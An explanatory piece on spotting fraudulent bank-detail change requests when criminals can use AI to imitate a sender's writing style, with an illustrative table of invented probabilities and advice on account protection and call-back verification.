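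As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose companies receive 10,000 requests to change bank details, 200 of them fraudulent. Of the genuine requests, 95% sound like the usual sender. So do 20% of the fraudulent ones if the fraudsters don't imitate the sender's style, and 90% if they imitate it well.

| | Without imitation | With imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of fraud if the request sounds right | 0.4% | 1.9% |
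| Chance of fraud if it sounds wrong | 25% | 3.9% |

Before Priya considers a request's style, the chance that it is fraudulent is 2%. If fraudsters can't imitate the supposed sender's style, a familiar style is reassuring and an odd one is a strong warning. If they can imitate it well, a familiar style gives her almost no evidence, and an odd one is a much weaker warning because most odd requests are then genuine, from people who were in a hurry or used a generic AI draft.

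A criminal who already controls the consultant's mailbox would gain fairly little from Writing Style, because they can read the old emails, reply within a real conversation, and give samples to any capable chatbot. The more serious risk is that someone takes over the consultant's ChatGPT account. They might then have a learned style ready to use and access to the connected apps. ChatGPT's approval card wouldn't help, because the intruder would be approving each email. Users should protect their ChatGPT account as carefully as their email, with a passkey or two-step sign-in, and disconnect apps they no longer use.

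Recipients need a check that doesn't depend on how the message sounds. Priya should call the consultant on a number she already has before changing the bank details. Replying to the email doesn't help if the criminal controls the mailbox, and a phone number in the message could be the criminal's. Making the call herself is also safer than trusting an incoming one, since software can imitate voices too. Checking that the email came from the consultant's domain isn't enough either, because an email from a stolen account passes that check.

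A company can make this routine by requiring a call and a second person's approval for every change of bank details, even when the request seems familiar or urgent. Staff then don't have to decide which emails look suspicious, or worry about offending a manager by checking. Families can agree on a question or phrase for urgent requests for money, as long as they never write it in an email or chat that an intruder could read.
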